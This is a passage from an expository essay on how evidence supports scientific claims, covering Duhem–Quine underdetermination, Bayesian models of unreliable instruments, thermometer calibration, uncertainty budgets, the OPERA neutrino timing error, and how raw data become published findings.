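In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, he held that a person's beliefs form a single web that meets experience only at its edges. Someone who expects brick houses on Elm Street and sees none could revise her belief about the houses, but she could also decide that she is on another street, that she is wrong about what brick looks like, or that she is hallucinating. Quine thought she could even revise logic or mathematics,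 and that she could keep any belief if she changed enough others. He did not think these choices equally sensible, and people normally make the smallest change that fits what they observe.

Duhem's group of hypotheses contains whatever the physicist used to derive and test the prediction, while Quine's contains everything she believes. *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* (Joy, 1979) argues that Duhem was not committed to the view that adjustments elsewhere can always save a hypothesis, though Adolf Grünbaum and others had read him that way. The four-premise argument requires only Duhem's version, since it is enough that the chemist's reading depends on a thermometer whose accuracy the paragraph does not establish.

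The four premises imply that evidence cannot prove a theory, but not that it cannot even make the theory probable. The encyclopedia entry *Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis* distinguishes these two claims. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) called the general thesis that evidence always underdetermines theory little more than speculation resting on "an impoverished account of induction". He may well be right, but observations would still not entail the claims they support.

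### Neptune and Vulcan

Uranus did not follow the orbit that nineteenth-century astronomers calculated from Newton's theory of gravitation and the seven known planets. Either the theory or the assumption that there were only seven planets could have been wrong. The astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each worked out where an eighth planet would have to be to disturb Uranus in this way, and in 1846 observers found Neptune.

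Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory either. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly faster than the theory implies. Astronomers again proposed an unknown planet, which they called Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun, but no such planet existed. Einstein's general theory of relativity later accounted for the discrepancy without an extra planet.

For both Uranus and Mercury, the theory and an assumption about which planets existed together implied an orbit that the planet did not follow. An astronomer could have checked every figure in both sets of observations without learning that the theory was safe to keep for Uranus and at fault for Mercury. Duhem had hoped that the "good sense" of physicists would settle such choices. He pointed out that Jean-Baptiste Biot gave up the particle theory of light after Foucault's experiment, though logic did not compel him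 to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the two planets leave little basis for this hope, since physicists using good sense would have posited an unseen planet both times. Doing so did at least lead astronomers to search for one. In the case of Uranus, a telescope pointed at the right part of the sky supplied new evidence about the auxiliary assumption itself, which the planet's orbit could not. The search for Vulcan, the planet posited to explain Mercury's orbit, was harder to interpret. Failure to see it counted against its existence only if observers could have seen so small a body so near the Sun, which was another auxiliary assumption.

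### How far a positive result should persuade

Probabilities show how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose the chemist has a detector with a light that should come on if his powder contains lead. Before the test, a reader gives probability h to the hypothesis H that the powder contains lead. With probability r, the detector is reliable, and the light comes on if and only if the powder contains lead. Otherwise, the light comes on with probability a whatever the powder contains.

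If there is lead, the light comes on with probability r + (1 − r)a, because a reliable detector will respond and a useless one may. If there is no lead, only a useless detector can light up, which has probability (1 − r)a. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability of lead after a positive result:

P(H | yes) = h(r + (1 − r)a) / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a]

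Bovens and Hartmann (2002) developed more general models of this kind in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*. Their models also allow for a hypothesis that makes the thing tested more likely without guaranteeing it.

Suppose a chemist tests powders for lead, and 10% of them contain it (h = 0.1). Her detector works with probability r, in which case its light comes on only if lead is present. When it fails, the light comes on half the time regardless (a = 0.5). If r is 0.9, then of 1,000 powders 100 contain lead, and the light comes on for 95 of them. It also comes on for 45 of the 900 without lead, so the probability of lead after a positive result is 95/140, or about 0.68. If r is 0.99, the probability is about 0.96. The chemist could write the same report in both cases, so the reader has to estimate r from what she knows about detectors.

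Repeating the test helps, but how much depends on what else she assumes. With r at 0.9, a second positive from the same detector raises the probability from 0.68 to 0.80, while one from an independent detector of the same quality raises it to 0.98. Bovens and Hartmann also found cases in which using the same detector twice gives more support. If r and a are both 0.2, two positives from one detector give a probability of 0.45, while one positive from each of two detectors gives only 0.36. A useless detector would seldom give two positives, so getting two from the same detector is evidence that it works.

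These figures rest on the assumption that a faulty instrument gives random results. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticised this assumption and modelled unreliable sources as systematically biased instead. Suppose a faulty detector always lights up, so that a is 1. With r at 0.9, the first positive result gives a probability of 0.53, and a hundred more from the same detector do not change it. The chemist's three readings agreed so well because his thermometer was faulty in this way.

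### Proof checkers and revisable logic

The same formula applies to a proof checker. Let H be the hypothesis that a file contains a valid proof, r the chance that the checker is sound, and a the chance that an unsound checker accepts the file. With h at 0.1, a at 0.5 and r at 0.99, the probability of H after acceptance is 0.96, the same as for the detector. This is an objection to premise 1 because a reader's confidence in a theorem then depends on a kernel and a computer as well as on the text.

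The objection is correct about the reader's confidence, which differs only in degree between the two cases. But whatever the value of r, the text contains everything that makes the theorem follow from the axioms. The reader can also raise her confidence from 0.96 to 0.9998 without the author's help, by running the file through a second, independent checker that she trusts equally. To check the claim about lead a second time, she would need another detector and some of the powder.

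Quine's view challenges premise 1 in another way. If experience can lead people to revise logic and mathematics, then the support for a theorem seems to extend beyond its proof to the whole web of belief. Quine's example was the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or not true. People might be tempted to give up this law to resolve difficulties in quantum mechanics. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied in 1990 that Quine had shown only that people can hold on to any belief, not that doing so is always reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, on Quine's picture, the standards of reasonableness are also part of the web and open to revision.

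Premise 1 can hold even if Quine is right. If physicists persuaded everyone to drop excluded middle, mathematicians could check the √2 proof and see that it still works. Logicians who do without excluded middle still reject a supposition that leads to a contradiction. The proof also relies on every whole number being even or odd, but they can prove that without excluded middle. Other proofs would fail, and readers could tell which ones by checking their steps. Premise 1 therefore needs more careful wording: a proof's text contains all the support for the claim that the theorem follows from these axioms by these rules. Readers of the chemist's paragraph, by contrast, could not work out from it whether his thermometer was accurate, whatever logic they used.

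### Testing the assumptions separately

Some philosophers accept that predictions need auxiliary assumptions but deny that much follows, because scientists often find out which assumption is at fault. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argued that probabilities can assign the blame. His example was that the Moon seemed to be slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the effect from Newton's theory, and its agreement with observation looked like a triumph. Adams later redid the mathematics and found a mistake, and the same observations now conflicted with the theory. But he couldn't find out by redoing the mathematics whether the tides were slowing the Earth's rotation, which would make the Moon seem to speed up.

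Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences were negligible. Dorling estimated that a scientist of the time would have given the theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6, independently of each other. If both were true, the observed speeding-up could not occur. If the assumption was false, the speeding-up was fairly likely, whether or not Newton was right. If Newton was wrong and the assumption true, it was 50 times less likely, because few rival theories would produce it either. Multiplying each prior probability by the relative chance of the observation gives:

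| Newton's theory | Friction negligible | Prior | Relative chance of the observation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 50 | 18 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| false | false | 0.04 | 50 | 2 |

The products add up to 20.06. Newton's theory accounts for 18 of that, so its probability falls only slightly, from 0.9 to 0.897. The probability of the assumption about friction falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

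Michael Strevens proposed a different Bayesian rule in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), for observations that bear on a theory only by ruling out its combination with the auxiliary assumption. The rule removes the first row and keeps the other priors in proportion, which lowers Newton's theory to 0.78 and the assumption to 0.13. Under this rule, the less probable of the two always loses the larger share of its probability, which Dorling denied is true in general. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, his method still lowers the assumption much more, to 0.067, and the theory to 0.56. Strevens's rule would lower the theory to 0.13 and the assumption to 0.78. To choose between the two methods, a scientist has to judge how well rival theories would explain the observation, and the observation itself does not settle that.

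Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, called Dorling's calculation a homework problem that can also be done in reverse: if the theory and the assumption are exchanged throughout, the blame falls on the theory. In her view, such numbers describe what a scientist believes but do not show that the belief is warranted. Mercury's orbit supports her view. An astronomer who applied Dorling's figures to it would have ended up about 90 per cent sure of Newton's theory and more than 99 per cent sure of some unseen body, and would have been wrong about both. She could hardly have given much weight to general relativity, which nobody had thought of yet.

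Mayo proposes testing the auxiliary assumption directly. She argues that a failed prediction gives no grounds for rejecting the theory until the assumption has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. The failure alone does not show that the assumption is false either. Without evidence about the assumption, the right conclusion may be that nobody knows where the error lies. Astronomers did something close to this kind of testing when they looked for Neptune, which suggests that Duhem's physicist can sometimes examine the parts separately, as the watchmaker does.

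Scientists who can run more experiments can therefore often solve Duhem's problem. A reader who has only the report is no better off, because premise 4 still holds. The test of the assumption is another experiment, with its own report and its own assumptions. The new assumptions may be much safer than the original ones, but they may also be connected with the hypothesis. Dorling treated theory and assumption as independent, whereas Bovens and Hartmann point out that both may belong to one broader theory. In one case they describe, an expert supplies a theory that makes an instrument look more trustworthy, and a positive result then supports the hypothesis less than it would have without the expert. Even their simplest way of checking an instrument relies on an assumption. An archaeologist can test a dating technique on artefacts that have dates carved into them, but only by assuming that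 the carved dates are correct.

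## How an instrument reading becomes a measurement

The chemist read 135 on his thermometer's glass scale and wrote that his powder melts at 135 °C. The reading describes the thermometer, and he inferred the powder's melting point from it. This inference is easy to miss because the two numbers are equal, but it uses most of the auxiliary assumptions his paragraph leaves out.

### Indications and outcomes

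Measurement specialists call what an instrument shows its indication, a term from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (OIML, 2012). *Calibration* (Tal, 2017) describes indications as the final states of a measurement process, so they need not be numbers and can be, for example, the angle of a needle or the colour of a paper strip. A measurement outcome is a claim about the thing measured, made up of a value and a statement of how uncertain that value is.

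A thermometer's indication is just the position of its mercury, so it cannot be mistaken in the way an outcome can. The outcome is a temperature inferred from that position using a model of how the mercury got there, and the model may be wrong. The height of the column depends on the temperature of the bulb, but also on how the glass expands and how much of the column sticks out into cooler air. Suppose a chemist uses a thermometer designed for complete immersion but leaves 100 degrees' worth of its column in air at about 40 °C. The exposed mercury expands less than the mercury in the bulb, so a reading of 135 °C is about 1.5 °C too low. A chemist who knows this will report 136.5 °C, and one who doesn't will report 135 °C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* calls accounts like Tal's "model-based" because they treat measuring as assigning values to the parameters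 of a model of the process.

### Calibration and traceability

Calibration establishes how an instrument's readings relate to known values. The *Vocabulary* defines it in two steps, which *Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine* explains using temperature. First, a technician exposes the instrument to known temperatures and records its readings. She then uses the relation between the two to convert later readings into temperatures.

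Suppose the technician puts the chemist's thermometer in melting ice, at 0 °C, and it shows 0.3. In steam from water boiling at normal pressure, at 100 °C, it shows 102.3. (These figures are invented.) If the error grows evenly with temperature, a true temperature T produces the indication I = 1.02T + 0.3. Solving for T gives T = (I − 0.3)/1.02, so an indication of 135 means a temperature of about 132 °C. But according to the magazine, the same temperature can bring a real instrument's indicator to several slightly different positions, so one position can correspond to several temperatures. The technician therefore gets a band around her line, and its width contributes to the uncertainty of every later outcome.

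She also applies her equation above 100 °C, the hottest point she tested, but her two readings don't show that the error keeps growing at the same rate up to 135 °C. She could avoid that assumption by using a certified reference material, in this case a pure powder with a certified melting point near 132 °C. IAS (2022), a body that accredits laboratories, defines a certified reference material as one whose documentation, from an authoritative body, states one or more property values with their uncertainties and traceability. Where nobody can supply a known value of the quantity, as in gravitational-wave detection, experimenters calibrate with artificial signals that stand in for real ones.

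A result is traceable when a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. The technician calibrated the chemist's thermometer against a better one, which was itself calibrated against an instrument in a national laboratory. The chain ends at the International Temperature Scale of 1990, which assigns temperatures to the freezing points of several pure metals, such as 156.5985 °C for indium.

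Each calibration certificate in the chain describes a comparison made on a particular day. *Type A evaluations for calibration designs*, from the US national measurement institute, NIST, tells laboratories to account for changes in the measurement process over time. It says laboratories used to treat the imprecision of the comparing instrument as the main source of random uncertainty. A reader who sees "calibrated" in a report should therefore want to know when the instrument was calibrated.

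### Testing a thermometer without a thermometer

A committee can choose the number assigned to indium's freezing point, but that choice doesn't ensure that indium always freezes at the same temperature. In *Inventing Temperature*, Chang (2004) asks how anyone could have found out that such points are fixed, since testing a thermometer requires knowing the temperature, which in turn requires a thermometer.

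In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that each workman graduated thermometers by his own standards, according to NYU lecture notes on the book *Inventing Temperature*. Fixed points such as boiling water could give thermometers a common scale, but only if their temperatures really were constant. Water with little dissolved air can heat well past 100 °C before it boils, so makers turned to the steam above the water, whose temperature is steadier. They had discovered that boiling water was unreliable by using thermometers they had graduated partly with boiling water.

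Thermometers that agree at the fixed points can disagree between them. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers have 0 and 100 marked at the same two points and equal divisions in between, the alcohol one shows 44 and the water one 26 when the mercury one shows 50, in figures that the NYU notes take from Chang. At most one of these liquids expands evenly with temperature. To find out which, if any, an experimenter would have to plot each liquid's volume against temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be right. Measuring temperature requires a law that links it to something visible, and testing that law requires measuring temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law.

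Defining temperature as whatever a mercury thermometer shows would avoid the problem, but somebody who prefers alcohol could define it differently with equal justification. Chang's answer is that scientists corrected their standards step by step, a process he calls epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast, introducing him, described this as inquiry that begins from an imperfect position and then uses its results to correct it.

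People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted a tube of liquid as a sign of it because the liquid rose in things that felt hotter. They could then use the tube to correct their sense of touch. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold into a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other, but the liquid in the tube settles at a single height. Such tubes also helped people find phenomena that always brought the liquid to the same height, and these became the fixed points of numbered thermometers. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault chose among thermometer fluids without assuming that any of them was correct. He checked only whether thermometers of the same type gave the same readings. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers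 filled to different pressures agreed closely, so he preferred air. Chang compares the process to a short-sighted person examining his own spectacles. He can't see the scratches on the lenses with the spectacles off, but he can if he wears them and looks in a mirror.

Iteration doesn't prove any thermometer correct without relying on another, so in that sense the circle remains. Regnault's test could expose a flawed thermometer, as it did with mercury, but passing it doesn't show that air thermometers are right. They could all be wrong in the same way, just as the chemist's three readings agreed with each other. Chang accepts this and offers iteration as an account of how science makes progress, not of how it justifies its standards from nothing. Some philosophers conclude from such loops that measurement outcomes do not convey facts independent of human interests. Isaac argues in *Epistemic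 Loops and Measurement Realism* that a modest realism survives, because successful measurement still picks out stable features of the world.

For a melting point, the circle matters less than it may seem to. Gas thermometers, platinum resistance thermometers and instruments that measure the glow of hot bodies work on different physical principles, and their readings now agree far more closely than those of mercury and alcohol did. They are unlikely to all be wrong by the same amount. The temperature scale is the best-tested part of what the chemist relies on, and the fault was in one particular thermometer.

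### Combining uncertainties

JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the standard guide to stating measurement uncertainty, treats a result as complete only when it comes with a statement of its uncertainty. The guide distinguishes uncertainty, the spread of values that someone could reasonably attribute to the quantity, from error, the difference between the result and the true value, which nobody can know exactly. A result with a large uncertainty may still happen to be very close to the true value.

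An experimenter can estimate a component of uncertainty from the scatter of repeated readings (a "Type A" evaluation) or from other information, such as a certificate or past experience ("Type B"). Either way, she expresses it as a standard deviation. If the result y depends on independent inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, their uncertainties combine as

u(y)² = c₁²u(x₁)² + c₂²u(x₂)² + …

where each c is the amount by which y changes when that input changes by one unit. When every input shifts the result by its own amount, each c is 1, and the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares.

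Suppose the chemist allows 0.2 °C for the thermometer's calibration, 0.3 °C for a difference in temperature between bulb and powder, and 0.4 °C for his judgement of when melting begins. The squares of these figures, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, add up to 0.29, so the combined uncertainty is the square root of 0.29, or about 0.54 °C. Adding the three figures directly would give 0.9 °C, which is too large because independent errors often partly cancel. That sum would be correct if the three errors always rose and fell together, and the guide has extra terms for inputs that are not independent. Small components add little to the total. The scatter of his three readings gives their average an uncertainty of 0.12 °C, and including it raises the combined uncertainty only to 0.55 °C.

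The formula covers only the sources of uncertainty that someone has listed. The guide assumes that the experimenter has tried hard to identify every significant systematic effect, and it states that an unrecognised effect cannot be included in the evaluation, although it contributes to the error. The chemist allowed 0.2 °C for a thermometer that was wrong by three degrees, so he would report 135.0 °C with an uncertainty of 0.5 °C for a powder that melts at 132 °C. His error would be more than five times his stated uncertainty, but a reader who checked the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

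### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

OPERA, a detector in the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, recorded neutrinos from a beam made at CERN, about 730 km away. Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed. In September, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. Light covers about 18 metres in that time. It takes 2.4 milliseconds to make the whole journey, so the neutrinos would have been travelling about 25 parts in a million faster than light, contrary to special relativity.

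The team could not time individual neutrinos because the protons that produced them left in bursts 10.5 microseconds long. Instead, they recorded the shape of each burst, added the shapes together, and found the time shift that best matched the total to the arrival times of 16,111 neutrinos. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 ns, and the systematic uncertainty, from twelve listed sources, was 7.4 ns. The largest source was the device that timed the protons at CERN, which contributed 5.0 ns. The square root of the sum of the squares of the two uncertainties is 10.1 ns. The 60.7 ns gap is 6.0 times that, which is the significance the team stated. If the list was complete and the errors followed a normal distribution, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 500 million attempts.

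The team analysed the data blind, using outdated settings from 2006 that they knew would give an absurd answer (1,048.5 ns early), so that nobody could steer the analysis towards an expected result. They applied the corrections, which came to −987.8 ns, only after calibrating everything. The Swiss metrology institute calibrated the satellite-based time link between the two sites, and its German counterpart checked the link independently. The team measured several delays in cables and electronics in two ways, by sending signals in both directions through optical fibres and by carrying an atomic clock from one end to the other. They surveyed the distance to within 20 cm and detected a 7 cm shift in the site caused by an earthquake in 2009. The result did not differ significantly between day and night, between seasons, or between neutrinos of low and high energy. When they put artificial time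 shifts into simulated data, the analysis recovered them to about 0.3 ns. Even so, they declined to offer a theoretical interpretation and said they would keep looking for "still unknown systematic effects".

Other physicists questioned the statistics in *A conceptual issue on the statistical determination of the neutrino velocity* (2011), which appeared the following month. CERN then supplied proton bunches only about 3 ns long, so that OPERA could match each neutrino to its bunch without the disputed method. Twenty neutrinos arrived, on average, 62.1 ns early, with a statistical uncertainty of 3.7 ns. That answered the statistical objection, but OPERA had timed these neutrinos with the same clock, so a clock error could have affected both results.

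The fault was a connector that was not fully plugged in, at the end of the 8.3 km underground optical fibre that carried a time signal to that clock. Less light got through, so the receiver took longer to respond and the signal reached the clock about 73 ns late. This made the clock run late, so the arrival times it recorded were too early. The oscillator in the master clock was also ticking slightly too fast, which made the neutrinos seem to arrive about 15 ns later than they did and cancelled part of the first error. Together, the two faults account for about 58 of the 60.7 ns.

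OPERA's physicists found the delay when they measured the fibre again at the end of 2011. They confirmed it with LVD, another detector in the same laboratory, by comparing when cosmic-ray particles crossed both. From 2008 until the repair, OPERA's clock was about 73 ns off relative to the periods before and after. In their corrected analysis, Adam and colleagues put the arrival 6.5 ns early, with uncertainties of 7.4 ns (statistical) and about 8 ns (systematic), which is compatible with the speed of light. The short bunches now gave −1.9 ± 3.7 ns.

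ICARUS, a neighbouring detector with its own timing electronics, had meanwhile recorded seven neutrinos from the same short bunches. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS*, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) reported that the neutrinos' travel time differed from light's by 0.3 ns, with uncertainties of 4.9 ns (statistical) and 9.0 ns (systematic). Because the two detectors shared a beam, their disagreement suggested a fault in OPERA's equipment rather than CERN's. CERN sent more short bunches in May 2012. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reports a difference of 0.10 ± 0.67 ± 2.39 ns from 25 neutrinos, averaged over four paths for the time signal. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012) repeated the OPERA measurement and reported 0.6 ± 0.4 ± 3.0 ns in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA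 detector in the CNGS*.

### What a reader of the first preprint could have detected

A reader in September 2011 could have checked all the arithmetic above and found it correct. She could also have found a good reason to doubt the result in the preprint, which cites the supernova of 1987. Neutrinos from that supernova travelled for some 168,000 years and reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before its light. But they had roughly a thousandth of the energy of CERN's neutrinos, so someone determined to believe the result could suppose that only high-energy neutrinos travel faster than light. The comparison was evidence of an error in the measurement, but it didn't indicate where the error was.

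The nearest clue to the loose connector in the preprint was a missing date. The preprint gives the fibre's delay as 40,996 ns, with an uncertainty of 1 ns, and adds that a portable atomic clock gave the same result, but it doesn't date either measurement. By contrast, it reports that one of the delays at CERN was measured three times in two years. A reader who knew the NIST guidance could have asked when the fibre was last measured, but several other delays are also undated, and she had no particular reason to pick this one. The fibre contributed 1 ns to a systematic uncertainty of 7.4 ns, but its delay turned out to be wrong by 73 ns.

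The preprint gave her a similar clue to the clock error. It describes the oscillator as highly stable and gives its Allan deviation, which measures how steadily a clock ticks. A clock can tick steadily at slightly the wrong rate, so this figure could not rule out the fault.

From the two clues, she would have known what to ask, but only someone at Gran Sasso could have answered. The delay had changed since it was measured, and nobody had noticed.

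### Theory inside the instrument

Every outcome in this section depends on theory, sometimes heavily, because it takes a theory to get from an indication to a value. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* cites the philosopher Dudley Shapere, who in 1982 described counting neutrinos from the Sun as observing the Sun's centre. The counts support conclusions about the core only if we accept a good deal of physics about how the Sun makes neutrinos and how they travel.

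An experiment can test a theory that its instruments rely on, though some people worry that this is circular. OPERA used satellite timing that includes corrections from relativity, and the team assumed that particles cross the detector at the speed of light. The experiment still produced a result that contradicted relativity, so the theory built into the equipment had not fixed the answer in advance. The timing corrections apply to satellite clocks and radio signals, and engineers test them constantly by using them for navigation. They would be just as accurate if neutrinos did travel faster than light.

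A test is circular when the instrument would give the same result whether the claim was true or false. Suppose someone wants to know whether mercury expands evenly with temperature, and measures the temperature with a mercury thermometer marked in equal divisions. Each degree will match an equal expansion however mercury behaves. Similarly, if the technician had no certified material and placed the thermometer's 135 mark by melting some of the chemist's own powder, the chemist's reading of 135 would be inevitable. If the technician calibrates with a different substance, the theory of the thermometer still concerns mercury and glass, but neither the theory nor the calibration implies anything about where this powder melts, so the reading could be 120.

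An instrument may be only partly independent of the values it is used to check. A chemist who doubts the melting points in a handbook gains little from a thermometer calibrated against other entries in the same handbook, because one mistaken standard could have caused errors in all of them. A platinum thermometer calibrated at the freezing points of metals would be a better check.

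## The steps of interpretation between raw data and a reported finding

The chemist had three readings and averaged them. Most published findings start from thousands or billions of readings, and researchers discard some, adjust others and combine them before publishing. The raw data are what the instrument first recorded. A report usually gives the result of each choice the researchers made, but seldom the data they chose from.

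### Three accounts of how data become a finding

In *Models of Data*, the philosopher Suppes (1962) used a psychology experiment to show how far a theory is from the records that test it. A participant sits in front of two keys and presses one whenever a signal lamp comes on. A light then comes on above one of the keys to reinforce choosing that key. According to the theory being tested, the light moves the probability of pressing that key a fixed fraction θ of the way to 1. If the probability of pressing the left key is p, it becomes (1 − θ)p + θ after a left light and (1 − θ)p after a right one. With θ at 0.1 and p at 0.5, the new probability is 0.55 after a left light and 0.45 after a right one.

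Nobody can observe θ, and the theory describes an endless series of trials, while the experimenter stops after 600. For each participant, she records the key pressed and the light shown on every trial. Suppes calls the records from all the participants together a model of the data, provided that they pass some statistical tests. The tests check that the lights followed the intended probabilities for every participant from the first trial to the last, and did not depend on earlier events. They assess whether the experiment was well run and do not test the theory itself.

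Suppes described five levels, with the theory at the top. The second level is models of the experiment, which specify such things as the number of trials, and the third is models of the data. The fourth is experimental design, such as deciding at random which key counts as which response. The fifth is everything the experimenter simply hopes will make no difference, including noise, smells, lighting and the phase of the moon. Once the data are in lists, every question about how well they fit the theory is formal, and a reader with the lists could examine it. The fifth level has no natural end, and experimenters report little of it.

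One of his examples shows how a fault can hide below the level of the theory. Some experimenters wanted a light to follow 60 per cent of left presses, so they arranged for it to follow exactly six in every block of ten. Chance would produce exactly six only about a quarter of the time, and thirty such blocks in a row in only about one experiment in a billion billion. The overall percentage is 60, as intended, but a participant who kept count could predict whether the light would follow the last press in each block.

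In *Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen and Woodward (1988) pointed out that nobody observes that lead melts at 327 °C, a statement the philosopher Ernest Nagel had offered as a law about observable things. An experimenter observes a scatter of thermometer readings, each of which depends on the purity of the sample, the workings of the thermometer, how quickly she notices the melting, and much else. If the small errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, the mean of the readings is a good estimate of the melting point. The readings are data, from which researchers infer the melting point, a stable feature of the world that Bogen and Woodward call a phenomenon. A theory of molecular structure might explain why lead melts near 327 °C, but no theory could explain why one particular reading was 327.4.

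Data are specific to the apparatus that produced them, but other kinds of apparatus should be able to detect the same phenomenon. In 1973 physicists at CERN detected weak neutral currents, interactions in which particles exchange a short-lived particle called the Z⁰. Their evidence was about 100 of roughly 290,000 bubble-chamber photographs. An American group using electronic detectors counted 8 of about 330 records from a crucial run as evidence for the same interactions. According to Bogen and Woodward, an effect that only one specialised technique can detect is likely to be an artefact produced by the technique itself.

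The French anthropologist Bruno Latour studied interpretation that happens before there are any numbers. In *Pandora's Hope*, Latour (1999) describes joining a botanist, a geographer and two soil scientists near Boa Vista, in northern Brazil, in October 1991. They wanted to know whether the forest there was advancing into the savanna or retreating. One of the soil scientists cut a clod from a measured depth and put it in a small cardboard cube, in a tray arranged by hole and depth. He held soil behind a hole in a book of standard colours and recorded the code of the nearest match, such as 10YR3/2. To judge texture, he and his colleague spat on some soil, kneaded it and argued until they settled on something between sandy clay and clayey sand. Once the geographer had written that down, they could throw the soil away. The codes and descriptions became a diagram in a report that leaned towards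 an advancing forest and suggested that earthworms were preparing the soil for it.

Hardly anything in this series resembles what came before it. On Latour's account, the report stays connected to the forest because someone can go back from the diagram to the notebook, from the notebook to a numbered bag, and from the bag to a hole in the ground. Without the labels on the bags, the report would lose that connection. At each step the team lost material and detail, which he calls reduction, and gained something easier to compare, calculate with and send to Paris, which he calls amplification. Latour insists that the chain must be reversible, but his own example is only partly so, because nobody can recover the kneaded soil from the words "sandy clay". A doubter can dig beside the old hole and judge a new handful, but that is a replication and doesn't check the original judgement.

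Latour explains how data get onto paper, whereas Suppes starts with the pairs already recorded. Bogen and Woodward add that a result's reliability often depends on local facts that neither good statistics nor good labels would reveal. For example, in the 1920s Ernest Rutherford's group in Cambridge and Hans Pettersson's in Vienna disagreed about whether carbon gives off protons when alpha particles hit it. Both groups relied on people counting tiny flashes on a screen through a microscope. The Cambridge group tested such observers and found that even trained ones could not reliably tell a proton's flash from an alpha particle's.

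### Who decides what counts as a phenomenon?

McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, objected that data alone do not determine which patterns are phenomena. An analyst can describe any set of readings as the sum of whatever simple pattern she chooses and some noise, because any difference between the pattern and the readings counts as noise. The chemist treated 134.8, 135.1 and 135.2 °C as a constant melting point with some scatter. The readings are closer to a line that rises by 0.2 °C with each trial, which none of them misses by more than 0.07 °C. A suitable curve would pass through all three. McAllister concluded that investigators stipulate which patterns count as phenomena, according to what they want to explain and how much noise they will tolerate. Kepler's phenomenon was that planets move in ellipses, and Newton's was a set of slightly different curves that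 fit the same observations more closely.

Woodward (2011), in *Data and phenomena*, restated the distinction between data and phenomena and defended it against its critics. The original paper already provides a basis for a reply, because on its account a phenomenon should appear again under other procedures. If the powder's melting point rises by 0.2 °C each time, the tenth reading should be about 136.6 °C, and the chemist can take that reading to check. McAllister anticipated this reply and noted that the larger set of readings will also contain infinitely many patterns. That is true, but most of the patterns that anyone named beforehand will not fit the new readings.

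McAllister is more convincing when he says that what counts as a phenomenon depends on the question an investigator chooses. One chemist may want the melting point at normal pressure while another wants to know how it changes with pressure, and each will treat as noise some of what the other studies. The philosopher Apel builds this dependence into the definition of phenomena, proposing that they are states of affairs that play particular roles in scientific practice. But an investigator's purpose doesn't determine the answer to her question, and McAllister himself accepts that the planets' motions are the same for everyone. Although dust in the Milky Way is a nuisance to a cosmologist and a phenomenon to an astronomer who studies the galaxy, the cosmologist may still be wrong about how much of her signal is dust.

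### From trigger to wording

BICEP2, a small telescope at the South Pole, recorded microwaves from one patch of sky between 2010 and 2012. Its data went through most of the steps typical of experimental work.

Triggering is the selection of which data to record. In the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, bunches of protons can cross 40 million times a second, too often to store every result. During the 2010s, electronics at each of the two largest detectors kept about 100,000 crossings a second, taking a few microseconds over each decision, and software then kept about 1,000 of those. The other 39,999 in every 40,000 left no record, so physicists cannot go back to them if they later learn they should have been looking for something else. They save a small random sample to estimate what the trigger misses, but it would almost certainly not include a rare and unexpected event. BICEP2's loss was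 much milder, because its electronics smoothed the signal and stored 20 samples a second. That rate cannot capture anything faster than 10 cycles a second, but the sky patterns the team wanted appeared at around 0.4 cycles a second.

In selection, analysts remove recorded data they judge faulty or irrelevant. The BICEP2 team cut stretches with electronic glitches, and over 90 per cent of the data survived that first round. A reader can reverse a selection if the team has kept the rejected data and stated its rule. With only the selected data, she can't tell whether the rejected data supported a different finding.

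A correction changes the recorded values to allow for a known effect of the apparatus, as OPERA's physicists did for the delays in their cables and electronics. BICEP2's detectors were not equally sensitive, so before and after each run of about 50 minutes, the team tilted the telescope up and down to look through thicker and thinner air, then scaled each detector's signal by its response. Scaling loses no information, so anyone who has the factors can reverse it, but a reader who doesn't have them must accept the corrected values.

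In background subtraction, analysts estimate how much of a signal comes from sources other than the one they are studying and remove it. The BICEP2 telescope swept back and forth across the sky. The team fitted a smooth curve to each sweep and subtracted it, and also subtracted the average of many sweeps, which removes anything that stays fixed relative to the ground. Both subtractions also remove some of the sky's signal. The team could use simulations to work out how much is lost on average and correct the total strength of the pattern, but the particular features removed are still missing from the finished map, and recovering them requires the earlier recordings.

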